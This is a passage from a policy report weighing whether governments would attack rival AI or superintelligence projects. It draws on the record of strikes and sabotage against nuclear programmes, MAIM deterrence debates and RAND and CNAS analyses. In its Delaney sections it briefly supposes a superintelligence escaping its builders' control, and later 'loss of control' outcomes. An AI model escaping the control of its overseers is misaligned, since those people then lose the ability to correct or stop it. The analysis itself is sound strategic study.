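American leaders could also recover if they misjudged China. If they tolerated its nuclear programme and China became more aggressive, they could still deter it with a far larger arsenal. A coalition that let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage could not count on deterrence afterwards. This is the most important reason that restraint over nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to what governments would do about a transformative project.

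The repeated Allied attacks on heavy water production in Norway may be the closest match in terms of L. The Allies feared that Germany would get the first atomic bomb, when no other country had one to deter its use. But they were already fighting Germany, so the raids did not risk starting a war, and K was little more than the losses and expense of the operations. For a coalition at peace, K would also include the damage from the war it might start.

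Civilian use gave nuclear facilities little protection. Osiraq was attacked although it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and so was Bushehr, which was meant to produce electricity. The same may be true of AI, so a rival should not assume that commercial work in a data centre rules out an attack.

Nuclear weapons seem to have protected the nuclear facilities of states that had them. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on such a state's facilities is Iraq's missile fire at Dimona, which came nowhere near the target. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not. The historical cases therefore suggest a much greater danger for a weak rival without nuclear weapons than for the United States or China. We cannot tell from them whether a rival's nuclear arsenal would still deter a government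 that expected the rival's project to make the government's own arsenal useless.

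## What past attacks achieved

Enemies have attacked the nuclear programmes of four countries that did not yet have a bomb: Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran. The first three never built one, and there is no sign that Iran has. The attacks may not be the reason. Germany lost a world war before its scientists had a working reactor, Iraq lost the Gulf War and then had to accept intrusive inspections, and Syria fell into civil war less than four years after Israel bombed its reactor. Other countries, such as Australia, considered a bomb and never built one, although nobody attacked them.

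It therefore helps to measure four things separately:

- physical damage, or how much of the target the attack destroyed
- delay, or how much later the rival could finish than if nobody had attacked
- the rival's later effort, in people, money and resolve
- the final outcome, or whether the rival ever finished

An attack can do well on the first measure and badly on the third. Delay is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the attack. Delay is also hard to account for in the test sL > K, which assumes that an attack either stops a project or fails, whereas attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly done something in between.

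Fuhrmann and Kreps examined the results of 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime attacks did less, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to having a bomb, so a coalition that waits for better evidence may lose its best chance of success. But an early attack is the hardest to justify under international law, and other countries are most likely to condemn it.

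### Osiraq, 1981

Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of Iraq's two French-supplied reactors in less than two minutes, before it had operated. Israel lost nobody in the raid, and many politicians treated it as a model for the next two decades. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, personally thanked the pilots. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that they had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. On this view, Iraq would otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it fought the United States in 1991.

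Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid had not substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of its yearly output ranged from about 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and a bomb needs several kilograms. American congressional researchers thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough for one weapon, even if it evaded every inspection. Iraq probably could not have produced plutonium secretly for long, because French technicians worked at the site every day and France could have cut off the fuel.

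Iraq would have had to divert plutonium from Osiraq in front of the French, which gives some support to Reiter's confidence in inspection there. Iraq did keep inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and later in the decade it built a large secret programme without their noticing, but it built that programme at sites they did not visit.

Reiter also thinks the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined. In September 1981, Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him that Iraq would need "something to deter them with", meaning the Israelis. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

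Those figures come from Jafar and another Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, whose reliability is disputed. A former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza came to think that Hamza exaggerated. History News Network cites a different figure from Hamza, of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years of the raid. The evidence that the programme grew is stronger than the evidence for how much it grew. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi scientist who says Hamza was hardly involved in weapons work, also recalls that the programme went "full speed ahead" with unlimited resources after the raid. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, may also have caused some of the growth.

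Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In her paper for the Belfer Center, she adds that Iraq meant Osiraq to provide experience it could use if it later acquired a more suitable reactor free from inspection, and never meant it to produce plutonium for weapons. Reiter, by contrast, thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb before the raid. Citing Hamza, he reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one.

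Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too hard to produce. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine for enriching uranium) and a plan for 1,000, and Jafar expected enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. Reiter replies that Iraq had also not solved several problems of weapon design, so it would probably have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

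Tamsett also argues that the raid made foreign suppliers more cautious. France did decline to rebuild the reactor, which Fuhrmann and Kreps count as an indirect benefit, but Iraq went on buying sensitive equipment abroad, including centrifuge technology from West Germany. Because Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors could confirm that Osiraq was in ruins, which reassured other governments even as Iraq's continuing secret work elsewhere gave them more reason to worry.

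The raid may have both delayed the programme and made it more dangerous. Hamza claims that without the raid Iraq would have had one bomb by 1990, but that the programme that followed was on course to produce six a year. Even if he exaggerates, counting only the months lost would leave out any increase in the programme's size. The Gulf War and the inspections and sanctions that followed eventually stopped the programme, and Iraq faced them when it did because it had invaded Kuwait.

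### Syria, 2007

Israel's raid on al Kibar is the best candidate for a lasting success. Syria had concentrated its project in one reactor, which it was building with North Korean help. After the raid, Syria cleared the site, denied that the building had been a reactor and did not strike back. No evidence has emerged that it tried to build another.

Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, cited both raids to argue for an attack on Iran, writing that neither Iraq nor Syria had ever fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this claim deeply misleading at best about Iraq. The claim is fairer about Syria, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made a second attempt very difficult anyway. Nobody can tell whether Syria would have behaved more like Iraq with another ten years of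 peace.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have broken about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran replaced the machines within months and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

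Iran might have expanded faster without Stuxnet, so rising output doesn't prove that the attack failed. But the rise does make a two-year delay hard to believe, unless Iran had been planning a much larger expansion. The sabotage was also less risky than an air campaign. It started no war, and Iran took time to work out why its machines were breaking. A government might have found the sabotage worthwhile even if the sceptics were right that it gained only a few months.

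### Iran since June 2025

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. They did more physical damage than any earlier peacetime attack, but how long they delayed Iran's nuclear program is disputed.

The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, from May 2026, reports that American agencies had thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes that preceded the 2026 war, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, roughly half a year longer. Two months of that war did not change the estimate, partly because American forces had concentrated on other military targets, though Israel did strike several nuclear facilities.

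Others think the attacks achieved far more. The White House said the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimated the delay to the programme at three to five years, but acknowledged that the uranium remained. The estimates may differ partly because the American figure is the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. Iran could start with uranium it has already enriched, but restoring the whole programme, with working plants and trained staff, could take much longer.

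The estimates therefore depend heavily on Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which could supply as many as ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since the strikes began. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst quoted in the Miami Herald article, said Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quotes Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks "the capability is largely still there".

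The intelligence estimate might be too pessimistic about the strikes, for two reasons. Israel killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks this has made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argue that Iran has lost much of its air defence and could no longer protect its sites if it rushed to build a weapon. Their argument is more about a future attack than about how long the past strikes delayed Iran.

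The attackers also lost much of their ability to monitor the programme. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began instead. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

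Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant since the June strikes. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss wider inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also said it feared that others might misuse information about its programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to a visit (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). An innocent state might fear that inspectors' reports would help the next attacker, but a guilty one would also have reason to claim that fear.

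It is too early to judge the effect on Iran's resolve. Iran has again committed to resuming inspections when conditions permit, and has long insisted that its programme is peaceful. But Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm in September about a site at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. The attacks of February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so any change in policy might reflect his successors' views as much as the damage to the programme.

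The 2026 war had far worse consequences than the raids on Osiraq and al Kibar. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply and caused an energy crisis. Reiter had warned in 2005 that an attack on Iran could disrupt the oil market. American officials also considered sending ground forces to seize the uranium, which would have added casualties and the risk of a longer war. The threat of further attacks remained despite a truce in April and a preliminary peace deal by June, both reported in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026).

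### What makes the damage last

A single bottleneck helps the attacker only if the rival cannot quickly repair it or find a way around it. Germany had chosen to use heavy water in its reactors, and the plant in Norway was its only source. Saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, but it was running again within months, and the Allies had to keep attacking. After losing the Osiraq reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, although that route was slow. Syria had neither a second reactor nor a second method under way.

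By 2025, Iran's enrichment plants were less of a bottleneck than they would have been ten years earlier, because they had already done most of the work of enriching its stockpile. Iraq had a similar but smaller advantage. Before the raid on Osiraq, France had supplied Iraq with some highly enriched reactor fuel, which was still there in 1990, when Iraq began a crash programme to turn it into a bomb. Some UN inspectors speculated that the programme could have produced a device by mid-1991, though Reiter doubts it. An attack on the machinery may therefore come too late if the rival can hide what the machinery has already produced.

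Knowledge is usually harder to destroy than buildings. Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that Iran, unlike Iraq and Syria when Israel attacked them, had enough skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly. Albright accepts that "knowledge can't be bombed" but thinks an attacker can destroy know-how, the practical skill that makes a design work. If so, killing scientists might delay a project longer than wrecking its laboratories. Before the Osiraq raid, Israeli agents may have killed three engineers working for Iraq, yet Iraq found thousands of people for the programme that followed the raid. An AI project's knowledge may be even harder to destroy, because its staff can copy software to other sites.

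In 1991, the United States and its allies did not know about many of Iraq's nuclear facilities, which limited their bombing. This was partly a result of the earlier raid on Osiraq. According to Reiter, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned from that raid to spread out and conceal their work. A successful attack can therefore lower later attackers' chances of success, even against a different country. This is another reason past success rates may be a poor guide.

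In a paper for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the stage of the programme also affects the rival's resolve. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, especially if its suppliers withdraw. A country that can already produce its own nuclear material needs less time to recover, has invested more, and has officials and scientists with an interest in continuing. She expected that attacking such a country, Iran for example, might speed up its pursuit of a bomb. For programmes between these stages, an attack could either discourage the country or push it to continue. This hypothesis rests on very few cases, but it fits the contrast between Syria, which apparently gave up, and Iraq, which had money and scientists and did not give up.

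She also asks what the attacker will do with the time it gains. A rival that is frightened by a raid and then offered neither security nor relief from sanctions has a stronger motive to build a deterrent and little to lose by trying. She notes that Iran, Iraq and Libya have all approached the United States with offers to trade away their nuclear capabilities for better relations. An attacker that negotiates during the delay might achieve more than bombing alone could, though the attack may also make a deal harder to reach.

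### What a delay is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how delay enters the test. Suppose the rival is about to finish, and the finished project would cost the coalition 10 a year for ever. With δ = 0.9, the total loss L is 100. An attack that delays the project by n years spares the coalition the first n years of that loss, so it saves

(1 − δⁿ)L.

If the attack causes the delay with probability s, it passes the test when

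**s(1 − δⁿ)L > K**.

The table assumes that the attack is certain to cause the delay and costs K = 20.

| Length of delay | Amount saved | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | No |
| 1 year | 10 | No |
| 3 years | 27 | Yes |
| 5 years | 41 | Yes |
| 15 years | 79 | Yes |
| Permanent | 100 | Yes |

The break-even delay is about 2.1 years, or nearly five if the attack has only an even chance of working. With these numbers, the half-year delay implied by the American estimates for Iran would not justify an attack, but Ben-Yishai's three to five years would if the attack were certain to cause it. Two governments could agree about the danger and the drawbacks of attacking, and still disagree about whether to attack because they expected different delays. Sabotage with smaller drawbacks needs to achieve much less. If K is only 2, a certain delay of about ten weeks is enough.

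Delay is worth more if something else might end the project in the meantime, such as a change of government, a settlement or a war that the rival starts. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this in each year of delay, a three-year delay saves 47 instead of 27, and the break-even delay falls to about one year. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, defended the Osiraq raid on similar grounds. He thought it had delayed Iraq just long enough for the Gulf War to intervene. If the coalition knew that it would have a complete defence against the project in a year, a one-year delay would be as good as a permanent one.

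An attack can make the rival more determined to finish, which can cancel the gain from delay. Suppose a half-hearted rival has only a 40 per cent chance of ever finishing, and the coalition would lose 100 if it did, so the expected loss without an attack is 40. An attack delays the project by five years, which reduces the loss from a finished project to 59, but it also raises the rival's chance of finishing to 80 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 59 = 47, so the coalition would have done better to leave the project alone, even ignoring any losses from the attack itself. Such an attack reduces the expected loss only if the rival's chance of finishing stays below about 68 per cent.

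This is roughly Braut-Hegghammer's worry about Osiraq. It also explains why a historian cannot judge whether a raid was worthwhile from evidence of a delay alone. The historian would also need to know how likely Iraq was to build a bomb if Israel had not attacked, which is what the sources disagree about most.

### Attacking again

A coalition that has only delayed its rival may have to incur K again when the rival recovers. In the example, if every attack costs 20 and reliably delays the rival by five years, attacking every five years has a total discounted cost of 20/(1 − 0.59), or about 49, which is less than the loss of 100 it prevents. If each attack gains only two years, the total is about 105, and the coalition would do better to accept the finished project. Attacking every eight months, the interval between the two attacks on Iran, would cost about 295, nearly three times the loss,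 though an actual government would not necessarily expect to keep attacking that often.

Later attacks may also delay the rival less. Suppose the first attack delays the rival by five years, but the rival then moves underground, so a second attack would delay it by only two. The first attack saves the coalition 41 and loses it 20. The second would save 19, slightly less than the coalition would lose by attacking, so the coalition attacks once and then gives up. The first attack was still worthwhile, but it only delayed the rival's success.

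A rival has good reason to rebuild if it knows that the coalition will not attack again. But if it expects each attack to delay the project by another five years, it knows that the coalition will keep attacking, and it may decide that rebuilding is pointless. The first attack can then end the project without destroying everything needed to restart it. This works only if the rival believes that it cannot hide the new sites or protect them so well that another attack would not be worthwhile.

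## What experts argue about attacks on AI projects

No government has openly attacked an AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence, so anyone estimating the chance of an attack has to reason from what states want and fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), expect great powers to carry out or threaten such attacks. Researchers at RAND think a war over AI is unlikely. Patell and Guest put these two groups at opposite extremes among the writers they cite.

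### The argument for mutual sabotage

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without bringing about its own ruin. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state with the only superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state.
2. Other states can sabotage an AI project, by means that range from covert cyberattacks to open strikes on data centres.
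3. They would rather risk sabotage than live with the danger, so they will threaten it.
4. The leading state, knowing this, will not try to build a superintelligence alone.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a threat of sabotage deters mainly by convincing the builder that it will not finish the project, rather than through fear of terrible punishment. Threatening sabotage that will probably fail therefore deters very little.

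Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer this both as a prediction of how states will behave and as a recommendation that governments make the arrangement more stable. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that some responses have confused the two. Someone could believe that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project and think this a disaster, or doubt that China would do it and wish the threat were more believable.

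### Delaney's estimates

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability. He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the attacker, though he thinks Russia may have a stronger motive because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. China therefore corresponds to the coalition in this report's question, but it lacks such overwhelming strength.

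He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has a superintelligence. By near-total disempowerment he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI systems took over AI research, and a superintelligence that escaped American control would be no better for China. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

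If China expects to be disempowered, Delaney thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. Most governments put their own survival first, and China could not rely on American promises. However, China might hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to keep up by stealing American systems.

He estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down after such an attack rather than risk a world war. The American public has little interest in global dominance, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But American hawks might see any retreat as weakness. Together, the three figures give four possible outcomes.

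| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it, but no attack causes a six-month delay | 28% |
| An attack causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| An attack causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that this process slows AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the delay has already happened when the United States decides whether to back down. His figures therefore imply a 42 per cent chance of a damaging attack, and a two-in-five chance that the United States refuses to back down after one. Refusal need not mean war, since the United States might keep building at better-protected sites.

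Even the 42 per cent figure excludes sabotage that causes a shorter delay, and attacks China might make if it feared a serious loss of power but not disempowerment. If China had a 10 per cent chance of making a damaging attack when it did not expect disempowerment, the total would rise to 45 per cent.

The estimates also leave out successful deterrence, the outcome MAIM's supporters most want. If American leaders foresaw an attack and never started racing, there would be nothing to delay, and the case would fall in the 28 per cent row as if the threat had failed. Delaney recognises that the United States might hold back for this reason but does not estimate how likely this is.

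He multiplies the three figures because he considers the claims "largely independent", but he also says that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The multiplication is still correct if 60 per cent is the chance that the United States backs down once China has attacked, but not if it is an average over all the American governments that might be in power, because China would be more likely to attack some of them than others.

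Suppose the United States is equally likely to have a cautious government or a defiant one, and that the cautious one backs down after 90 per cent of attacks and the defiant one after 30 per cent. If China attacks both equally often, the United States backs down after 60 per cent of attacks on average. If China can tell them apart, it might attack the cautious government 80 per cent of the time and the defiant one 40 per cent. The United States then backs down after 70 per cent of attacks, and Delaney's 25 per cent rises to 29. But a government close to building superintelligence might be both the most frightening to China and the least willing to stop. If China therefore attacks the cautious government 40 per cent of the time and the defiant one 80 per cent, Delaney's figure falls to 21 per cent.

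Delaney's result depends more on the three estimates themselves. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the result from 25 per cent to 15, and raising each by ten increases it to 39. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and people who accept all his reasons could easily differ from him by ten points on each.

### Why RAND's researchers expect no war

Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AI is unlikely in absolute terms, and they reach the same conclusion in a later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both versions use the four variables that Clark quotes: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

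War becomes likely when all four conditions favour it. Leaders would have to believe that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and that they could use force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, they may think they have time to catch up. If the four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all four would be met only 6 per cent of the time. But a very high value on one can make up for a low value on another. Under the test sL > K, for example, a large enough loss L justifies an attack that will probably fail.

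Burdette and Demelash may disagree with Delaney less than their conclusions suggest. They estimate the chance of a war, whereas his definition of an attack includes cyberattacks, which he thinks are much more likely than missile strikes. A 42 per cent chance of damaging sabotage is compatible with a low chance of war if sabotage rarely leads to fighting.

Burdette and three colleagues later examined preventive war alongside five other ways AI might lead to conflict, such as accidents and bad advice from AI systems. According to RAND's summary of their article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, they think none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Deterrence would not protect a small rival without nuclear weapons, so their conclusion is less reassuring about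 an attack by a dominant coalition on such a rival than about war between the United States and China.

Rendall and colleagues share these doubts about preventive war but are less confident that it will not happen, because states have fought such wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They suggest that seeing an intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds. If so, a low estimate of the chance of preventive war made today could be out of date within months.

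Some experts also describe how an AI race could contribute to a war that starts for reasons other than stopping an AI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in any crisis there. Delaney adds that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Most recorded attacks on nuclear facilities likewise came during wars or continuing conflicts.

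### A coalition that is already ahead

MAIM mainly concerns a trailing state that attacks the leader. Burdette and Demelash think a leader that attacks to stay ahead is the greater danger, because they consider war more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than when it is trying to prevent one.

An example with invented numbers shows why that might be. Before anyone has the technology, the coalition cannot be sure that the rival's project is dangerous and has only ordinary means of stopping it. Let π = 0.5, s = 0.3, L = 100 and K = 40. An attack would save 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, much less than K. Now suppose the coalition has finished its own system and the rival is close to matching it. The coalition has seen what such a system can do, so π rises to 0.9. The system also helps the coalition find and disable the rival's project and defend itself against retaliation,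 so s rises to 0.6 and K falls to 15. The rival's success would hurt the coalition less, because the coalition would keep its own system, so L falls to 60. An attack would now save 0.9 × 0.6 × 60 ≈ 32, more than twice K.

Finishing first may therefore not end the coalition's temptation to attack. The prospect of it may also frighten the rival, giving it more reason to hide its project or use force before the coalition's system is ready. But a monopoly does not always lead to war. The American nuclear monopoly ended peacefully in 1949. And if the coalition's new system improved its defences enough to reduce L to 25, an attack in this example would save only 13.5 and would no longer be worthwhile.

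### Where the red lines would be

An AI project can grow by one data centre or one slightly larger training run at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. The most commonly proposed red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but Delaney points out that even this happens gradually.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to mark. Another worried that a line drawn too early would hold back beneficial work. A coalition that attacked as soon as a rival crossed such a line could start a war over a technicality,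 but if it waited for an unmistakable intelligence explosion, it might be too late.

The builder could take advantage of this by expanding in small steps. Suppose it needs ten steps, each of which adds 10 to the coalition's loss, and that s = 0.5 and K = 20. Stopping any one step saves 5, which is less than K, while stopping all ten saves 50. A coalition that judges each step separately will therefore never attack, but one that expects the remaining steps will attack at the start. The builder may wrongly assume that it is dealing with the first kind of coalition.

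Delaney lists counterarguments to MAIM's critics, drawing partly on a response published by Hendrycks and Khoja. One is that a threat can deter without a clear line. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. Another is that limited attacks can show where the line is.

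The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. NATO and Russia have decades of experience with each other's flights, and a pilot who goes too far can turn back. A government that has spent heavily on a superintelligence cannot reverse course as easily, and it has no earlier incidents to learn from. It also may not control the project that alarms its rivals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

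### Whether the threat is believable

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He had criticised MAIM earlier in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which he wrote with his colleagues Rehman and Mueller. Peter Wildeford and Delaney also argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work.

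Part of this disagreement is about how much an attack has to achieve. Having hundreds of targets to hit would matter if China had to destroy the American AI industry, but Delaney considers a six-month delay enough. In the earlier example of a rival about to finish, a six-month delay reduced the attacker's loss of 100 by only 5. That might justify low-risk sabotage, but it would not justify a missile strike on a nuclear power. The delay would be worth more if China used it to catch up, because the threat to China comes from the gap between the two countries' systems.

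Hendrycks and Khoja base their case on the size of the danger. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely and might overcome their nuclear deterrents. An American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a builder could do to earn some trust.

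Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the danger, the threat of an attack may not deter a builder. A very large L makes it believable that a state would attack, but it doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed. A builder that expects to survive the sabotage may go ahead anyway, and the two sides then end up in the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

The builder may also think the attacker is bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. He suggests China could show it was serious by starting with mild attacks and gradually making them more severe.

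### Whether sabotage would lead to war

States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, but a physical attack on another country's civilian AI projects would break with accepted behaviour. It might also provoke a stronger response than the attacker intended. AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so a government could mistake an attempt to delay a training run for the start of a wider war. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems.

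Delaney counters that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happened. Whether it makes sense to begin that way depends on how the warning affects later attacks. Suppose the coalition loses 2 by launching a mild attack, which has a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project, and 20 by launching a severe one, which has a 50 per cent chance. With L = 100, starting with the severe attack gains 50 − 20 = 30 on average. If the warning doesn't change the severe attack's figures, trying the mild attack first, and the severe one only if it fails, gains 18 + 0.8 × 30 = 42.

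If the mild attack leads the rival to protect its project, and this cuts the severe attack's chance of success to 30 per cent, the gradual approach gains 18 + 0.8 × 10 = 26. The coalition would do better to begin with the severe attack. So if a rival can protect itself quickly, the coalition has a reason to skip the stage at which the two sides might have negotiated. This reason would be weaker against a nuclear power, because a severe attack would cost far more than 20.

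A coalition might also attack by mistake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence deserves further study because it could slow AI development on both sides. But they acknowledge that a state might wrongly believe a particular data centre was being used to train its opponent's most advanced system, perhaps because the opponent had begun to hide its work. Hiding a project to protect it from sabotage could therefore lead a rival to attack the wrong site.

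Accepted ideas about strategy can change, and Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. But governments developed nuclear deterrence over decades. If AI advances as fast as supporters of MAIM expect, governments may have to work out the rules during the first crisis.

### Whether governments should want it

Even a correct prediction would not settle whether governments should encourage mutual sabotage. Delaney compares three futures: the United States races to superintelligence alone, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or sabotage leads to nuclear war. His comparison depends on how bad the war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how much better or worse sharing the future with China would be than US domination.

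Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control of superintelligence after a race and a 90 per cent chance after a slowdown. Suppose also that a safe future is worth 100 if the United States dominates it and 80 if the two countries share it, while nuclear war or loss of control is worth nothing. The expected value is then 60 for racing and 72 for a slowdown. Delaney estimates that the United States would back down after 60 per cent of attacks. If it otherwise either keeps racing or goes to war, sabotage is better than letting the race continue only if fewer than three in ten refusals to back down lead to nuclear war. If people were equally likely to keep control after a race or a slowdown, there would be no reason to want sabotage in this example.

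The choice also affects how governments should build data centres. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want them far from cities and military bases, and without the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor and disrupt them with less risk of war. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends nearly the opposite, "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to strengthen its AI infrastructure and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

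Peace might hold if sabotage would clearly work, because the builder may not start, or if it would clearly fail, because the coalition would have no reason to attempt it. The period when a vulnerable project is becoming well protected could be dangerous, because a coalition that sees this happening has a reason to attack while it still can.

### The CNAS report

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, published a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. *Superpowers and AGI* assumes, rather than predicts, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, is close or already exists. It uses "informed speculation" to consider how the United States and China would compete.

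Much of the report argues against alarm. The first country with AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI development as it does in Silicon Valley. This partly supports Delaney's doubt that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. CNAS also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it hard for governments to tell whether a rival was close to AGI or already had it.

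None of the nine recommendations in the executive summary calls for a strike. The closest is to run an exercise on when and how the United States might step in against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with China about AI.

Stokes was more explicit at an online event in September, where he said the United States should start preparing for situations in which it would have to take extreme measures to stop China, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He said agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Stokes was proposing to plan for strikes rather than carry them out, but a foreign government might still feel threatened.

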